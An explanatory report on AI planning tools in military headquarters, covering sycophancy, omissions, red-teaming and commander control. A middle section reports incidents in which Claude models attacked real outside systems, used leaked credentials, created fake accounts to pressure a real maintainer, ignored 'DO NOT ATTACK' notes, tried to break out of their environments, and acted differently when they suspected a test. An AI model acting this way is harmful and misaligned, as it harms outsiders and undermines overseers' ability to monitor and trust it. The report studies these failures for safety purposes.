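| | Enemy reserve in the north | Enemy reserve in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Southern crossing | 90% | 15% |
| Assault at the bridge | 50% | 80% |

The southern crossing is the better choice only if the staff is more than about 62% sure that the reserve is in the north. One honest source would make the staff 80% sure, which is enough to justify the crossing, but a planted source should leave it only 50% sure. The staff now knows that its plan depends on the tanks by the bridge, and can send a scout to look at them before the crossing begins.

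Software could remove each important report in turn and check whether the recommended plan changes. This would catch plans that depend on a single false report, but it would miss a deception in which several false reports support one another, or in which every report is true and only the enemy's purpose is hidden.

The US government has funded research on the models themselves. Defense One mentions GARD, a programme on making models resistant to misleading inputs, and TrojAI, which looks for hidden faults that somebody has planted in a model. This work has to continue during a war, since both sides will adapt. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software fix can take hours to deploy, while retraining personnel takes weeks. They couldn't estimate how long it takes to notice the deception, because that depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks.

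## When the model itself misleads the staff

A planning tool can mislead its users even if no enemy has touched its data. These cases have different causes and require different ways to catch them, though people often call them all deception. There is fairly good evidence that models leave things out of planning documents and treat doubtful reports as fact. The evidence that models deliberately mislead people comes mostly from cybersecurity tests, in which the models misled outsiders rather than their own users.

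In the river example, four different things could go wrong:

- Invented fact: the tool states that the bridge can bear 70 tonnes. None of the documents gives a rating, and the model has produced a plausible number.
- Agreement-seeking, which researchers call sycophancy: the commander has mentioned liking the assault at the bridge. The model raises the weight on speed from 3 to 5 in the decision matrix, and the assault overtakes the downstream crossing.
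- Unfaithful rationale: the tool recommends the downstream crossing and cites the firm ground there, but it would have recommended the same crossing if the ground had been soft.
- Model deception: an agent has the task of getting the plan approved by evening. It tells the operations officer that engineers have inspected the bridge, although it has a message saying they haven't, because the truth would delay approval.

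*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects, which avoids the question of whether software has intentions. Output is deceptive if it gives people a belief that contradicts the model's own, they act reasonably on that belief, and their action helps the model towards its objective. The invented bridge rating is not deceptive under this definition because the model gains nothing from it. The flattering ranking is a borderline case, since training may have rewarded the model for pleasing people. Somebody must still work out what the model's "own belief" is, which is often the hardest part of applying the definition.

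### Invented facts and missing ones

Models invent facts much less often than they did a year ago. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise declining to answer. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, the best model scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and only three models scored above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a harder version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

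Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and, judging by its score, about 12% incorrectly. It declines to answer or gives a partial answer to the remaining 9% or so. When it doesn't know something, it is still more likely to give a wrong answer than to admit it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right, but it gives a wrong answer to only 4% of those it fails to get right. A staff that can look up missing facts might well prefer Gemini.

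These questions test memory, while a planning tool works mainly from documents. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to staff work. It gave 20 models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asked for a mission analysis. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail items, and another language model graded each analysis against them. The best model passed 62% of the items.

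About 60% of the failures on required content were plain omissions, and only 1.6% involved incorrect or unsupported content. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". A reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake, but a planner needs to know which governments will open their ports. The Air Force's report of no hallucinations in DASH-3 is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out omissions of important facts.

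The 1.6% probably understates how much the models invented. The grader didn't have the original documents, so it could detect an invented bridge rating only if one of the items covered it.

The experts had also listed specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the part of the brief on known facts, the models made 44% of the mistakes they could have made. This figure may be too high, because in a sample of 42 such items the grader found about 19 mistakes and most of the human planners found about seven. In their notes, the planners blamed confusing pass-and-fail labels, and the team corrected 13 items before the main test. The benchmark also has no briefs written by people for comparison, and people leave things out too.

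Officers can catch some inventions by checking the plan against the forces they have. Li and colleagues describe a plan in WARBENCH that turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 two-man sniper teams, which anybody with the unit list could have questioned. For a figure such as a bridge rating, the tool should give a source, and somebody should open it. To catch omissions, an officer can pick a few paragraphs from the division's order and check whether the brief used them.

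### Advice that leans the commander's way

Sycophancy comes partly from how companies train models. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *PARROT* (2025) cites an analysis of about 15,000 such comparisons, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%. The effect is small, but training repeats it many times.

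A sycophantic agent can do more harm than a sycophantic chatbot. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) warns that such an agent may build a user's wrong assumption into its plan, or pass on only the search results that support the assumption. If the commander has said that the enemy reserve is in the north, the agent might leave out the one report that places it in the south. The staff would then see a plan that looks well supported, with no sign of flattery.

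The best evidence on how sycophancy affects decisions is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting a share price. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had initially leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the reverse.

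Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the arguments and discounted the flattery. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, users' choices converged less, though they still didn't move further apart than without AI. Choices also converged less among people who used AI less often.

The participants in this experiment knew what they had told the chatbot, so they could discount its agreement. But in a headquarters, a commander who gets a ranked list of options from the plans officer may not know that the officer's prompt mentioned which one the commander favoured. Human officers also flatter commanders, and they have careers to protect, so it is unclear whether they or the software would give more slanted advice.

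A staff can test for the problem by giving the same documents to two fresh sessions and telling one that the commander favours the bridge and the other that the commander favours the downstream crossing. If the ranking follows the stated preference, that suggests the model is deferring to the commander. However, *BASIL* (2025) points out that a changed answer can be a reasonable response to new evidence. The commander's willingness to accept heavier losses to save time is a legitimate reason to change the weights, but a liking for the bridge is not. The simplest protection is to keep the preference out of the prompt and fix the weights first, as Army doctrine requires for the criteria.

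### The incidents at Anthropic

A model can invent an explanation to fit its answer. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models fabricated reasons for conclusions their users had supplied. The most detailed recent evidence comes from four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test against a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model got into real outside systems.

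Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software site, and 15 outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new software. The model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database, and repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company. An internal research model concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet, and attacked a neighbouring system before it recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic has studied a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth.

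Anthropic blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned one.

In July the company said that the models seemed to attack because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it regretted relying on what the models wrote about themselves. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be real. During the incident, the model clearly wrote that it was real at only 1% of its actions.

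Anthropic then edited the record at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, and reran the model from there. With stronger signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. So a belief that it was in a simulation can't have been the main reason for its actions, at least while there was some doubt. When the record stated outright that the host was on the live internet, the model did not use that route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

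This bears on the earlier disagreement between Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning, and Scale AI, which distrusts such records. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw only the instructions, actions and results, but only about 1% when it could also read the model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning had led the monitor to dismiss actions it would otherwise have flagged. But in the research model's case, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm. A staff could get some of the benefit of both approaches by judging the plan before reading the explanation.

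A staff can also test a stated reason by changing it and running the tool again. If the tool cites firm ground at the downstream crossing, the planner can tell it that the ground is soft. If the recommendation stays the same, the firm ground wasn't decisive, though there could be other good reasons for the recommendation. Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the plan itself. In the WARBENCH plan with the invented sniper teams, the stated way to protect a hospital was not to fire tank guns at it, but the plan also ordered troops to shoot at fuel cans in the courtyard.

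### Deliberate deception

Mythos 5 behaved worse in a separate incident in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model sent a malicious change to a software project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

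The fake accounts meet Chen and colleagues' definition of deception, because they were meant to create a false belief that would help the model finish its task. Mythos 5 called the people it dealt with "personas", so one might argue that it was only deceiving characters in a game. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, which made it increasingly clear that the maintainer was real. With all 16, the model usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every rerun. When the notes also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 reruns.

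A model's answers about its work may be a poor guide to what it will do. If an agent reports that the engineers have inspected the bridge, the staff should ask the engineers or look at a log the agent can't edit. Asking the agent whether it is sure is a much weaker check.

Chen and colleagues' claim that deception is inevitable in systems with enough capability and incentive looks too strong, because models differ widely. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models tried in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and two never did. One of those two, GPT-5.5, held back mostly because it expected practical obstacles, not because it objected to the harm, so its score isn't reassuring.

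There is much less evidence of models deceiving their own users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that its operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. This is weak evidence that the model adjusted its answers to its audience. The effect is small, and adjusting answers is very different from hiding a plan.

How far these findings apply to planning depends on the tool, because an agent that can send messages or task drones can act recklessly by itself, while a chatbot that only drafts text can't. The incidents involved models that had their cyber safeguards turned off, were instructed to attack something and worked for many hours. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues give no evidence about other kinds of work. But Anthropic also ran simulated tests in ordinary software and data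 engineering, where Mythos 5 tried to break out of its permitted environment in 59% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. So recklessness isn't limited to hacking, but it varies greatly between models. The findings on omissions apply best to planning because they come from planning documents.

### An agent that moves between exercise and live data

Suppose an agent spends a week helping the brigade rehearse the river crossing. It orders a bridging company forward many times, but no trucks move because this is an exercise. The staff then connects the agent to the live network for the real operation. The live reports look much like those of a well-made exercise, with the same map and units. If the agent acts as if it were still in the exercise, it could send a real company down a road under enemy fire.

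The incidents suggest that a staff shouldn't rely on the model to detect the change from simulation to live operation. Anthropic points out that many training environments are simulations, which may make models more likely to assume they are in one. A line at the top of the prompt saying "this is now live" is weak protection, because instructions have less effect as a session continues. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%.

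It would be safer to start a new session with a separate login, and to give the exercise agent no access to live systems. The software should also mark each message and report as live or exercise, since an unambiguous label affected Mythos 5 far more than realistic details did.

The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. The research model began to stray from its task after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic reran the task from that point with an instruction that allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended it within four turns every time. A planning agent should be able to report that no course of action meets the commander's criteria, so that it has less reason to distort the facts to make one fit.

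Buyers may make this harder by choosing agents that rarely stop to ask. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one its employees found more usable. That version was trained with a penalty for unnecessary questions and without some of the training in respecting boundaries. The company now calls that omission a mistake.

### Why a clean test may mean less than it seems

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of real cases but never when it detects a test. If it detects half of the tests, testers will measure a violation rate of 10%. If it detects 95%, they will measure 1%. A model can therefore appear safer because it has become better at detecting tests, even if it breaks the rule just as often in real cases.

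This makes the improvement since Mythos 5 hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits) in only 2% of the runs by Järviniemi and colleagues. Later Anthropic models behaved much better but raised this possibility far more often. In Anthropic's replication, the share of runs with a severely harmful action fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to about a third for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found less biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5 given more training in respecting boundaries, so some of the improvement is probably real.

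*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, signs inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

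A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. It may be more careful if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, but if it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may decide that nothing it does will hurt anyone. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack a real network.

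Military exercises contain plenty of clues that a model is being tested, such as invented countries and messages stamped "exercise". Good conduct in an exercise is still evidence of how the model will behave in real work, but a staff would learn more by also planting a few errors in its routine work, which has fewer signs of a test.

### From bluffing an enemy to misleading a commander

Bluffing an opponent in a wargame does not show that a model will eventually deceive its own side, though some people draw that conclusion. Payne describes the false signals in the nuclear crisis games as spontaneous deception, but the rules allowed them, and a model that never bluffed would have been playing badly.

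In the games, the models could predict how an opponent would read a signal and plan around it, so the risk of deception can't be dismissed on the ground that language models lack the ability. The games are much weaker evidence of how a model is disposed to treat its users. One model wrote in its reasoning, "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit", and the researchers could read this before the move took effect. This is much like a staff officer planning a feint and briefing the commander on it, which nobody takes as a sign of disloyalty.

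The AISI incident is more worrying than the bluffs, because the maintainer was not an opponent and the task did not authorise the deception. But the maintainer was still an outsider, and Payne's games had no commander for the models to report to. To learn whether a model would deceive its own side, researchers could have it bluff the enemy and report to its commander in the same game, under rules that make it less likely to win if it reports honestly.

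## What human red-teaming can and cannot catch

In the river example, the planning tool, the wargame and the written summary all start from the same map, so their agreement is no evidence of where the enemy's tanks are. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argues more generally that AI has not removed uncertainty from command, and has embedded it less visibly in every link of the chain. A human red team is therefore needed to test the shared picture from outside. A good one can catch errors that no number of simulated battles would reveal. But it isn't enough alone, because the evidence for its methods is mixed, it can read only a fraction of what software produces, and its own organisation can restrict what it does.

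### Reviewing the river crossing

Suppose the tool recommends the southern crossing, and two officers who had no part in the plan have two hours to review it. They might proceed like this, leaving the tool's explanation of its choice until last:

1. Trace the key claims to their raw sources. The officers start with the claims that would sink the plan if they were false, above all that the enemy's reserve is in the north. As Krohley (2025) writes in *Anchoring Intelligence*, the US military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs. So the officers open the drone video itself instead of relying on the software's label. The tanks in it haven't moved for two days, and an ally's report that seemed to confirm them cites the same video.
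2. List the assumptions, including any that the plan presents as facts. The brief lists "no armour near the southern site" as a fact, but nobody has looked inside the wood opposite. All the staff really knows is that no sensor has reported any armour there.
3. Ask what the enemy would want the system to believe. An enemy who wanted the brigade to cross in the south would want the reserve to appear in the north. This doesn't prove that the report is false, but it does show which report to check hardest.
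4. Build a rival explanation of the same evidence. Perhaps the tanks are decoys and the reserve is in the wood. The officers look for something that would differ between the two stories, such as fresh tracks or fuel trucks, and ask for a scout. More video of motionless tanks would fit both stories.
5. Alter the inputs and run the tool again. With the reserve in the south, the tool recommends the bridge instead, so the choice depends on the position of one enemy unit.
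6. Record any dissent for the commander. The officers write down what they doubt, why, what would settle it and by when. The commander should get this in their own words, since a summary by the planning tool might leave it out.

AI makes the fifth step much faster, because a staff working on paper would need hours to wargame a plan again. The first and fourth steps still take a lot of work, as they require access to original reports and somebody to go and look. A hurried team will be tempted to run 50 variations on the computer and skip the scout. But the computer can vary only the inputs that somebody thinks of changing, so if nobody thinks of the wood, it will keep recommending the southern crossing.

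### Do these methods work?

US intelligence agencies have used similar procedures, called structured analytic techniques, for decades, and a 2004 law made them compulsory. Yet RAND observed that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques improved their analysis.

The analysis of competing hypotheses, one of the best-known techniques, resembles the fourth step. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks how well each item fits each explanation. Only inconsistencies count towards the score, and the explanation with the least evidence against it wins. This can give strange results. Suppose four reports strongly support a northern reserve and one strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. If the only evidence about a southern reserve is one weak report in favour and one weak report against, it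 scores −1 and wins. That answer would be right in the river example, but only because the four reports supporting a northern reserve didn't count.

In a randomised trial of the technique, 50 British intelligence analysts judged which of four invented tribes a detainee belonged to, using 12 clues with known probabilities. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% among analysts who worked in their own way and 177% among those who used the technique. The average error was also larger with the technique, at 26 percentage points against 21. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results suggest only that the technique didn't help.

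Analysts who used the technique were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but their answers were no more accurate. The instructions told everyone to assume the clues were true, so the trial can't show whether the technique helps people spot planted evidence. A later review of six experiments found little or no overall benefit, and possibly some harm.

Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' accuracy more than the technique did. Rescaling each person's probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by about a third, and averaging everyone's rescaled answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people. Averaging random answers reduced error by a similar amount, so much of the benefit probably came from smoothing out extreme guesses. Still, it takes little effort for two or three reviewers to write down separate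 probabilities before they discuss the plan.

The evidence on premortems is a little better. In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. In one experiment, teams of Army cadets (52 people) planned and carried out six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military method of checking plans. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer. This is about as close as the research gets to a brigade's situation, although the teams were small and checked their own plans.

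Other studies suggest that people often find problems without acting on them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, particularly compared with imagining success, but did not lead them to do more to improve their results. They also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. A military staff that did the same might list fog as a risk without checking whether it had misread the map.

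*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. On average, each team thought of 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, yet few teams simplified theirs.

Researchers also tend to measure what is easy to count. Collins's *The premortem* describes an experiment in which teams spent 45 minutes looking for risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. The researchers counted the teams' ideas and comments and asked participants how well they thought the method had worked, but neither measure shows whether the plan improved. None of these experiments had outsiders review an AI-written plan, so they don't show what share of the flaws in such a plan a red team would catch.

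### Millennium Challenge 2002

A human opponent can expose a plan's flaws and still fail to change what the organisation concludes about it. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). US Joint Forces Command ran it to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for future wars. The exercise involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and combined live and simulated forces. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, led the enemy side, Red, against the American side, Blue.

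In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) writes that Red expected Blue to intercept radio and satellite traffic, so it sent its most sensitive messages by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights on the control towers. After Blue issued an ultimatum and more amphibious ships arrived, Van Riper decided that war was coming and struck the fleet first. Red had rehearsed the air attack the day before with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and he saw no reaction from Blue. An assessment from mid-July had described Red training for a near-simultaneous strike on an important American ship. Someone who had asked for another explanation of that training might have anticipated the attack.

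A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The exercise controllers ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships that Blue needed to continue. The simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, but when the naval officer later removed every hit by those missiles, only one more ship survived.

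From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to his chief of staff. The controllers had Red's air defences turn on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four defended islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

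There were practical reasons for some of this. Live units had a fixed timetable, real operations competed for staff and computer memory, and participants would have learned much less from an exercise that ended after a few days. Resetting a game after a defeat is sensible, but the scripted battles that followed can't show that the concept works against an enemy who is trying to win. The official final report nevertheless called the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

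Van Riper's account is one side of a bitter dispute, and the set-up may also have helped Red. The scenario skipped the weeks in which Blue deployed, so Red could not harass Blue's ships on their way, but the ships were already inside the Gulf when play began. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how a real war would have gone, though much better evidence that Blue's plan depended on Red waiting to be attacked.

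Van Riper wrote down his objections within days and publicly called the exercise "rigged". The Pentagon released his report, with parts blacked out, only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it. Until then, outsiders couldn't compare it with the official version.

Interference by a wargame's organisers is easier to miss when the game uses AI. In 2002, Red's players knew that the rules stopped them from starting attacks at night. In software, one setting could have the same effect, and the commander would see only a high success rate. Any report of such a game should list what the rules prevented the enemy from doing and any results the organisers changed.

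### China's override drills

Chinese military writers want officers to practise challenging AI before they have to do it in a war. According to Defense One, PLA Daily warned in April 2025 that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in its training data. The newspaper recommended adding deception to simulations and running wargames in which people practise spotting and overruling bad advice. Later commentary suggested designing these games so that instructors can see when officers override a wrong algorithm and can have them explain why.

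In June 2026, the newspaper also warned about AI that endorses choices its users have already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A drill could include this fault along with false sensor reports.

Suppose a drill contains 20 recommendations from the software, five of which are bad because the instructors planted false data. An officer who rejects all 20 catches every bad one but also rejects 15 good ones. If the instructors count only the bad recommendations that officers catch, they will teach officers to distrust the software whatever it recommends. They also need to count the good recommendations that officers reject, and include some runs with no planted errors.

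Defense One gives no results from these drills, and articles in PLA Daily don't show how many units carry them out. The drills may also make officers look better at catching errors than they are, because people who know that an exercise contains planted errors will probably search harder than they would in the middle of the night during an ordinary operation.

### How many plans people can review

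A red team's value depends on both how good it is and how many plans it has to review. The numbers in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose that 10 of 100 plans have a serious flaw, and the red team catches 70% of the flawed plans and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones.

| | Red team flags | Red team passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound plans | 18 | 72 | 90 |
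| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The review reduces the share of flawed plans from 10% to 4% (3 of 75) among the plans it does not flag. Only 7 of the 25 plans it flags are flawed, so the staff also has to recheck 18 sound plans.

Better planning software would make the red team's warnings less reliable. If only 2 plans in 100 were flawed, the same team would on average give 1.4 correct warnings and 19.6 false ones, so about one warning in 15 would be right. Each flaw it caught would matter as much as before, but a commander who had heard a dozen false alarms might start to ignore the warnings.

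Now suppose that AI produces 1,000 plans, 100 of them flawed, and the reviewers still have time for only 100. If they choose at random, they will see about 10 flawed plans and catch 7. The other 93 get through, 90 of them unread. Of the 975 plans that go forward, 9.5% are flawed, barely less than the 10% there would be with no review.

For a single brigade, the problem may be smaller than this suggests. The brigade can carry out only one plan, so the reviewers can concentrate on the one the software recommends. The flaws may also share a cause. If all 1,000 plans rely on the map with the tanks in the wrong place, checking the map once exposes the error in every plan. A team short of time should therefore check the shared evidence first and the recommended plan second.

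The recommended plan still deserves more suspicion than an average one. The software chose it because it did best on the map, so if the map is wrong, it may be the plan that benefits most from the mistake. A higher headquarters that receives plans from many units can't solve the problem this way either, because it may have to rely on all of them.

### Human and AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 1,000 plans. It is well suited to catching errors that take patience to find, such as the fuel shortage that an agent found in the staff college's wargame. It could also choose which plans people read. Suppose it picks out 200 plans, including 80 of the 100 flawed ones, and the human team reviews a random half of those 200. The team would then see about 40 flawed plans and catch 28, four times as many as before. It would still miss 72, including the 20 that the AI didn't pick out, which may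 be the hardest to notice.

The main weakness of an AI reviewer is its lack of independence from the planner, particularly if both use the same model. Both copies have learned from the same text, so if the planner misses the possibility of a night attack, the reviewer probably will too. Telling the reviewer to be critical may produce more objections, but it doesn't add any knowledge that the planner lacked. If the reviewer works from the planner's summary, it also can't detect that the planner left out a report.

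Suppose that 6 of 10 flaws come from the model's blind spots and 4 are ordinary slips. A second copy of the model catches 10% of the blind-spot flaws and 90% of the slips, while a human team catches 70% of both. If each reviewer's misses within a category are independent, the averages are as follows:

| Reviewers | Flaws that remain, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One copy of the same model | 5.8 |
| Two copies of the same model | 4.9 |
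| Human team | 3.0 |
| One copy, then the human team | 1.7 |

The second copy adds little because it mostly misses the same flaws as the first. But if all 10 flaws were slips, one copy would miss only 1 and the human team would miss 3. A different company's model would probably share some of the blind spots, but fewer than a second copy does. People aren't fully independent either, since two officers who went to the same staff college as the planners may share their assumptions about the enemy.

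Humans and language models are harder to compare on knowledge of the enemy. A language model has read more about foreign armies than any officer, but a specialist may know the habits of a particular commander. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers used a computer model to estimate how Blue's attacks would affect Red's communications. They assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper writes that they dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on how Red's commander worked. This information was already in Blue's database but had gone unused. A modern language model with access to that database might have found it sooner.

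*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a group of students in a class at the US Army's staff college who had no intelligence officer and asked Claude to judge which of five enemy courses of action was most likely. After 40 reports, Claude put the chance of an envelopment at 60–65% and the chance of a different attack at 30–35%. The students gave more weight than Claude did to bridging equipment that pointed to the other attack. They let Claude keep its assessment to see which view later reports supported.

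Keeping two assessments in parallel takes little effort and preserves disagreement whichever side is mistaken. Noll and McConnell believe that arguing with Claude gave the students a deeper understanding of the situation. But they had no comparison group, and they don't report whether Claude or the students interpreted the bridging equipment correctly.

### Is human red-teaming necessary?

Human red-teaming is not enough. Even the fairly capable team in the example passes 3 in 10 flawed plans, and Van Riper's experience shows that an organisation can carry on much as before after a team has found the problem.

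Whether a plan needs a human red team depends on the stakes and on what else could reveal a mistake. The first draft of a timetable doesn't need one. Even for the river crossing, a scout who reached the wood could resolve more doubts than two officers watching a video. But someone has to doubt the map before anyone sends the scout, and software that works from the same map is unlikely to flag a problem with it. Until AI reviewers with separate evidence have proved reliable at flagging such problems, a plan that sends half a brigade across a river should get at least a short review by people who didn't help make it.

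This supports the staff-aid view for a headquarters that produces a few important plans and gives reviewers time to trace the evidence. It gives much less support to relying on human review when software produces hundreds of plans. Most of those plans then go forward unread, and the headquarters is delegating the work to software even if its procedures still require a human check.

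## Does the commander still decide?

In the US and NATO planning systems that are publicly known, a person still approves the plan. But software can settle much of the choice beforehand through the courses of action it generates, ranks and leaves out. In experiments, people have sometimes trusted AI advice too much and sometimes too little, though none of the main experiments had a commander choose between plans. The rules deal mostly with who may authorise force, and much less with whether that person was in a position to judge.

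### Approving a plan and judging it

A commander has formal authority over a plan if nobody may carry it out without the commander's approval. To exercise effective judgement, the commander must also understand the options, be able to reject them, and have enough time to do both.

If the brigade commander at the river has one hour to review three COAs, each gets 20 minutes, which is enough to follow it on the map and question the staff. With thirty COAs, the commander has two minutes for each, about as long as it takes to read a page. The commander signs the order in both cases, so the signature doesn't show how much time each COA got.

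Ten staff officers could each read three COAs, spending ten minutes on each one, and leave the commander half an hour to hear the results. The commander would then mostly judge the officers' summaries, as commanders in large headquarters already do.

The commander's power to reject a plan also depends on how much time is left. The brigade has 16 hours for its own planning. If a new plan takes five hours and the first one is ready at hour five, the commander can reject it and still have time for two more attempts. If the first plan isn't ready until hour 14, rejecting it takes time from the battalions, so the commander may well sign a plan that seems poor. Fast software can therefore strengthen a commander's judgement, as long as the headquarters doesn't fill the saved hours with more options.

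Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a commander can be in control without examining every option, which supports the case for delegation, since commanders already leave most details to subordinates. But Chin and colleagues also think control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A commander who sets a clear intent but learns only after the battle that the software interpreted it differently was not in control, even though nobody took away their authority.

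### How software shapes the choice

If the staff asks a planning tool for ways to cross the river tonight, every course of action it produces will involve crossing tonight, and none will include waiting six hours for a scout to search the wood. Action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over waiting, is one of the human weaknesses that Wood and colleagues say decision-support software may make worse. A commander comparing 30 ways to cross may not notice that they all share the assumption that the force should cross tonight.

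Ranking narrows the choice further, often by predicted chance of success. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research showing that few combat models other than physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated. They recommend extra scrutiny for any tool that predicts what people will do. Suppose a tool runs two COAs 1,000 times each and reports success rates of 74% and 71%. That gap could easily be due to chance even if the simulation were perfect, but a ranked list would show only that one COA came first.

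People also often choose differently depending on how a result is worded. "Succeeds in three runs out of four" and "loses the bridgehead in one run out of four," for example, could describe the same plan.

Omissions are the hardest to notice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a case in which a target is about to move and an analyst asks the software for new options using only the aircraft already overhead. The software proposes a strike, noting that the available bomb has a larger blast radius and that the estimate of civilian harm has changed. The commander and the legal adviser can then weigh the risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. Without that note, they could approve the same strike in good faith while picturing a smaller bomb.

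Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, so the aim should be to test the filter. The commander could ask for one discarded course of action chosen at random, the one that does best on expected losses alone, and the case for waiting. This might take ten minutes and requires no knowledge of how the software works. The staff should also freeze the list during the review, because a Pentagon tool described in Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, could otherwise change the options while the commander is reading them.

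### Evidence of too much trust

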